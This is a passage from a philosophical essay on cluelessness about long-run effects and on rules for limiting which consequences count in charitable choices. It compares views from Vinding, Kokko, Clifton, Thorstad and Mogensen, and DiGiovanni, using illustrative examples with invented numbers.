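The two models would lead to very different priorities. In the 700-year model, between a quarter and a half of the value falls in the first century, so the near-term benefits of bednets could still count for a lot. In a purely cubic version of the other model, only about 0.0004 per cent falls in that century and the most valuable year is some 3,000 years away, so the model is not really limited to consequences that anyone can assess.

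Vinding offers the models only as illustrations. He says that a limit on scope needn't involve time, and that it could vary by subject, since astronomers can predict planetary orbits much further ahead than meteorologists can predict the weather. He leaves the exact limit open and expects it to change as knowledge grows.

### Effects that cannot guide a choice

Kokko (2026), in *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, tries to derive the cut-off from what it takes to have a reason. We can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing also has effects. To choose for a reason, we need to know of something that favours one option over another, and effects we are clueless about can't give us that. They may matter enormously, but they are no more use in making a decision than events we can't influence. Kokko calls the boundary of what we can assess the cluelessness horizon, and concludes that impartial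 people should base their decisions only on effects inside it.

This is different from caring less about the future. Suppose scientists become able to predict reliably that a building project will cause a harm of 1,000 units in 2300. Someone with a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year would count that harm as about 0.3 units in 2026. Kokko's chooser would count all 1,000, because the harm is now inside the horizon. She also has a reason to pay for research that might extend the horizon, because she would count the effects beyond it if she could predict them.

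Kokko compares the argument with the philosopher Nicholas Maxwell's answer to the problem of induction, the puzzle of why past regularities should be a guide to the future. Maxwell argues that if the world has no structure we can learn, no method will give us knowledge, so we lose nothing by assuming that it has one. Kokko likewise sees acting on the effects we can assess as the only bet available.

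But as one reader replied to Kokko, a clueless donor could instead follow a different moral view, or accept a limited form of consequentialism for its own sake. The same reader objected that doing good on balance is a different aim from doing good to some individuals without knowing the overall balance. Someone who cared about the overall balance needs a separate reason to adopt the narrower aim.

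Kokko imagines learning that our actions could affect only our own town over the next century. Helping the town would still be worthwhile, no matter how much happened elsewhere. That seems right, but we would then know that nothing elsewhere depended on our choice, whereas a clueless donor knows that a great deal may depend on her choice. Kokko's conclusion holds only if unknown effects are as irrelevant as absent ones, a claim close to the one Hedden disputed in the previous section.

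*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* defends the related view that impartial reasons don't have to rest on a prior estimate of total expected welfare. On this view, cluelessness should make us modest about how much impartial reasoning can establish. DiGiovanni starts from the opposite assumption, that to prefer an action impartially, we need some reason to expect it to be better overall.

### Giving a group of reasons no weight

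Kokko acknowledges that the horizon argument closely resembles Clifton's earlier proposal in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* (2025). Clifton describes making a decision as giving each reason a weight and adding up the weights. Maximising expected welfare is a special case, in which each weight is a probability multiplied by an amount of welfare.

For the choice between bednets and wishes, Clifton divides the reasons into two groups:

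score of a donation = weight of its direct effects + weight of its later effects

The direct effects favour the nets. He knows no principled way to weigh the reasons that concern later effects against each other, so he suggests giving them zero weight as a group and letting the direct effects decide.

Clifton denies that this amounts to believing the later effects cancel out. Suppose the nets lead by 9 on their direct effects, and a new study gives the donor reason to think their later effects are 20 worse than she had supposed. If she had believed those effects cancelled exactly, she would now prefer the wish by 11. On his proposal, she may be as unable as before to weigh the later effects as a group, in which case their weight stays at zero and she still buys the nets.

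Clifton admits that there won't always be a clear boundary between reasons we can weigh and reasons we can't, but he argues that every method involves some arbitrariness. People who use precise probabilities have to choose exact numbers, and those who use a range have to choose where it ends. Clifton wasn't sure he accepted the proposal himself, and he and his colleagues later formalised the idea as bracketing.

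### Deciding with limited time

A person might also ignore distant effects because considering them is a bad use of her time. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, point out that even getting up early has some chance of changing the far future. Modelling all the possibilities before deciding would take years. Maximising expected value with precise probabilities doesn't help, because it depends on differences between tiny chances that people can't reliably tell apart. For example, if getting up early had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in had a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a similar one, she ought to sleep in.

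Thorstad and Mogensen suggest asking how a person should decide instead of which option is best. The two questions can have different answers. In one of their examples, Frank buys shares because voices in his head tell him to. If the evidence happens to favour those shares, he has chosen the rational option by an irrational method.

How much of the future to consider then depends on the decision:

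| Decision | Evidence to gather | Effects to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Giving away $1 billion | A lot | Long-term effects of projects that aim at them, and nearer effects of health and poverty projects, all in detail |
| Giving away $500 | Some, unless a larger organisation can decide instead | The same effects, in outline |
| When to get up | None | Short-term effects, in outline |

They doubt that even someone with $1 billion to give away would gain much by modelling the effects of health and poverty projects beyond several hundred years.

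One reason is that the extra work soon costs more than it improves the decision. Another is that a more complicated model can make worse predictions. Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The irreducible error comes from chance in the outcome. Bias is the model's tendency to predict too high or too low, and variance measures how much its predictions change when someone fits it to different data. Adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last would barely reduce the bias, but it would encourage the model to pick up accidental patterns. Suppose a simple model of a charity's value has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, while one with dozens of long-term factors has a bias of 1 and a variance of 20. Apart from the irreducible error, the simple model's expected error is 13 and the detailed one's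 is 21. (These numbers are invented.)

Testing can give us reason to trust a simple rule. For example, researchers know that picking the tennis player you have heard of predicts winners quite well, because they can check the match results. They can't check whether considering only the next ten years leads to better results over ten thousand. Thorstad and Mogensen count the lack of tests as a reason to distrust long-term models, but the short-term rule is untested too. DiGiovanni adds that a rule's success in familiar settings is weak evidence about its effects on a much larger scale.

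Saving effort is the stronger argument, since there is no point in thinking further if it won't improve the decision. But tossing a coin takes even less effort than considering the next ten years. To prefer considering those ten years, a person must believe either that near-term effects are some guide to the total or that it is proper to decide on near-term effects alone. So the procedural argument can justify stopping at a certain point, but she needs something like Kokko's argument to justify acting on what she has found.

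### A donation that turns harmful

DiGiovanni tests such limits by comparing a gift to the Humane Slaughter Association with spending the money on oneself. The gift prevents painful deaths, but after some date T, it might increase wild animal suffering by making meat from larger farmed animals more expensive.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose T is 20 years away. The gift does 10 units of good a year until then and 4 units of harm a year for the next century, while spending the money on oneself is worth zero. With each year's effects arriving at the end of the year, the gift's total is:

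| Rule | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count 20 years | 200 | Give |
| Count 50 years | 80 | Give |
| Count 100 years | −120 | Spend |
| Count 120 years or more | −200 | Spend |
| Discount at 3% | 79 | Give |
| Discount at 1.5% | 18 | Give |
| Discount at 1% | −26 | Spend |
| Discount at 0.5% | −94 | Spend |

Like the choice between projects N and F, this one depends on the cut-off. The gift is better at any cut-off before year 70 and worse at any later one. A gradual discount doesn't avoid the problem, because the donor has to choose a rate, and the better option changes at about 1.27 per cent.

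Some discount rates have an independent justification, such as Stern's 0.1 per cent for the yearly risk of extinction. At that rate the gift is worth about −175. But this rate only allows for the chance that the effects never happen, and doesn't limit the evaluation to what the donor can assess.

Evidence about forecasting could in principle justify a particular weight for each year's effects. If the donor weights them by the share of a forecast that survives on Bernard's preferred estimate, the gift is worth about −25. At the upper end of Bernard's uncertainty range, still assuming the noise grows steadily, it is worth about 40. This method is less arbitrary than choosing a round number, but the existing data can't settle whether to give.

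Averaging over several limits doesn't settle it either. Suppose the donor divides her belief between counting 50 years, which gives 80, and counting 100 years, which gives −120. The gift is better only if the 50-year limit has more than 60 per cent of the weight. DiGiovanni asks for some reason, however vague, to think that the limits in favour of giving outweigh the others. He doesn't require exact weights, but if the donor can say only that the 50-year limit deserves between 50 and 70 per cent, she is clueless again.

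This weakens Vinding's argument but doesn't defeat it. The size of the weight makes no difference when the only alternative to a limited view is one that gives no guidance, but it matters when two limited views disagree. Vinding can reply that he never tied his approach to discount rates. DiGiovanni answers that any other limit on scope needs the same kind of justification, and he considers bracketing a relatively promising place to look for one. Vinding's approach still gives clear advice when every limit the donor finds plausible leads to the same action.

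### Does the horizon have only one place to be?

Kokko has a better answer to the problem of T. The horizon depends on what the donor knows, so she never has to choose between 50 years and 100. If she can predict the harm in years 21 to 120, it lies inside the horizon, and she should count it and keep the money. If she can't tell whether the later effects are good or bad, she should leave them out and give.

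Suppose instead that she is sure the later effects are harmful but knows only that the harm is between 1 and 6 units a year. The gift's total value is then between −400 and 100 units. She knows that the early effects are good and the later effects are bad, but she is clueless about whether they are good or bad overall, so she can't use her cluelessness to decide which group to drop.

DiGiovanni made a similar objection to Clifton's proposal. A donor might say that bednets save lives and that she is clueless about their other effects, which gives her a reason to buy them. She could just as well single out a possible future with an astronomical number of happy lives. If she is confident that the nets make this future less likely by increasing the risk of extinction, and clueless about their other effects, she has a reason not to buy them. Without an argument for dividing the effects one way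 rather than the other, she can't use the method to decide whether to buy the nets.

Kokko replies that this future lies beyond the horizon if the donor can't estimate how likely it is, or how much the nets change its likelihood, without making up numbers. Kokko accepts that recognising cluelessness takes judgement, but DiGiovanni relies on the same judgement when he says that we know some things and are clueless about others. Someone who thinks we can never draw this line should doubt ordinary knowledge too.

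The reply deals well with the astronomical future, since nobody has a serious estimate of how a bednet affects it, but not with cases where both groups of effects pass the test. The reader who objected to Kokko gave the example of a campaign to reduce consumption of animal products, which might be good in expectation for farmed animals, bad for wild ones and unclear for both together. The problem is that there are two good places to draw the line, and they favour different choices. As the reader pointed out, this isn't a problem of scepticism. Clifton's comparative defence doesn't help much either, because a little arbitrariness is tolerable only when it doesn't change the answer.

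The procedural approach has a different problem. Suppose two million people each have $500 to give, and each reasonably considers only the next 20 years. Together they would give the slaughter charity $1 billion. A single donor with that sum ought to look further ahead, and if she found the later harm, she would keep the money. Thorstad and Mogensen's advice to let a larger organisation decide would solve this if one exists and has studied the question. But if the small donors know that nobody has studied it, the low stakes of each gift are a poor reason to ignore the gifts' combined effect.

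In a follow-up essay, Vinding suggests that people who find no guidance in any consequentialist view can fall back on reducing suffering on the basis of virtues. DiGiovanni also thinks that other values, such as integrity and care for the people we love, can guide someone who is clueless about the impartial good. He argues that the boundary between those values and impartial consequentialism isn't arbitrary, even if every boundary between one consequence and another is. Such values may be enough to rule out cruelty or breaking a promise. But a compassionate donor considering the slaughter charity still has to decide whether to take into account the wild animals of year 50.
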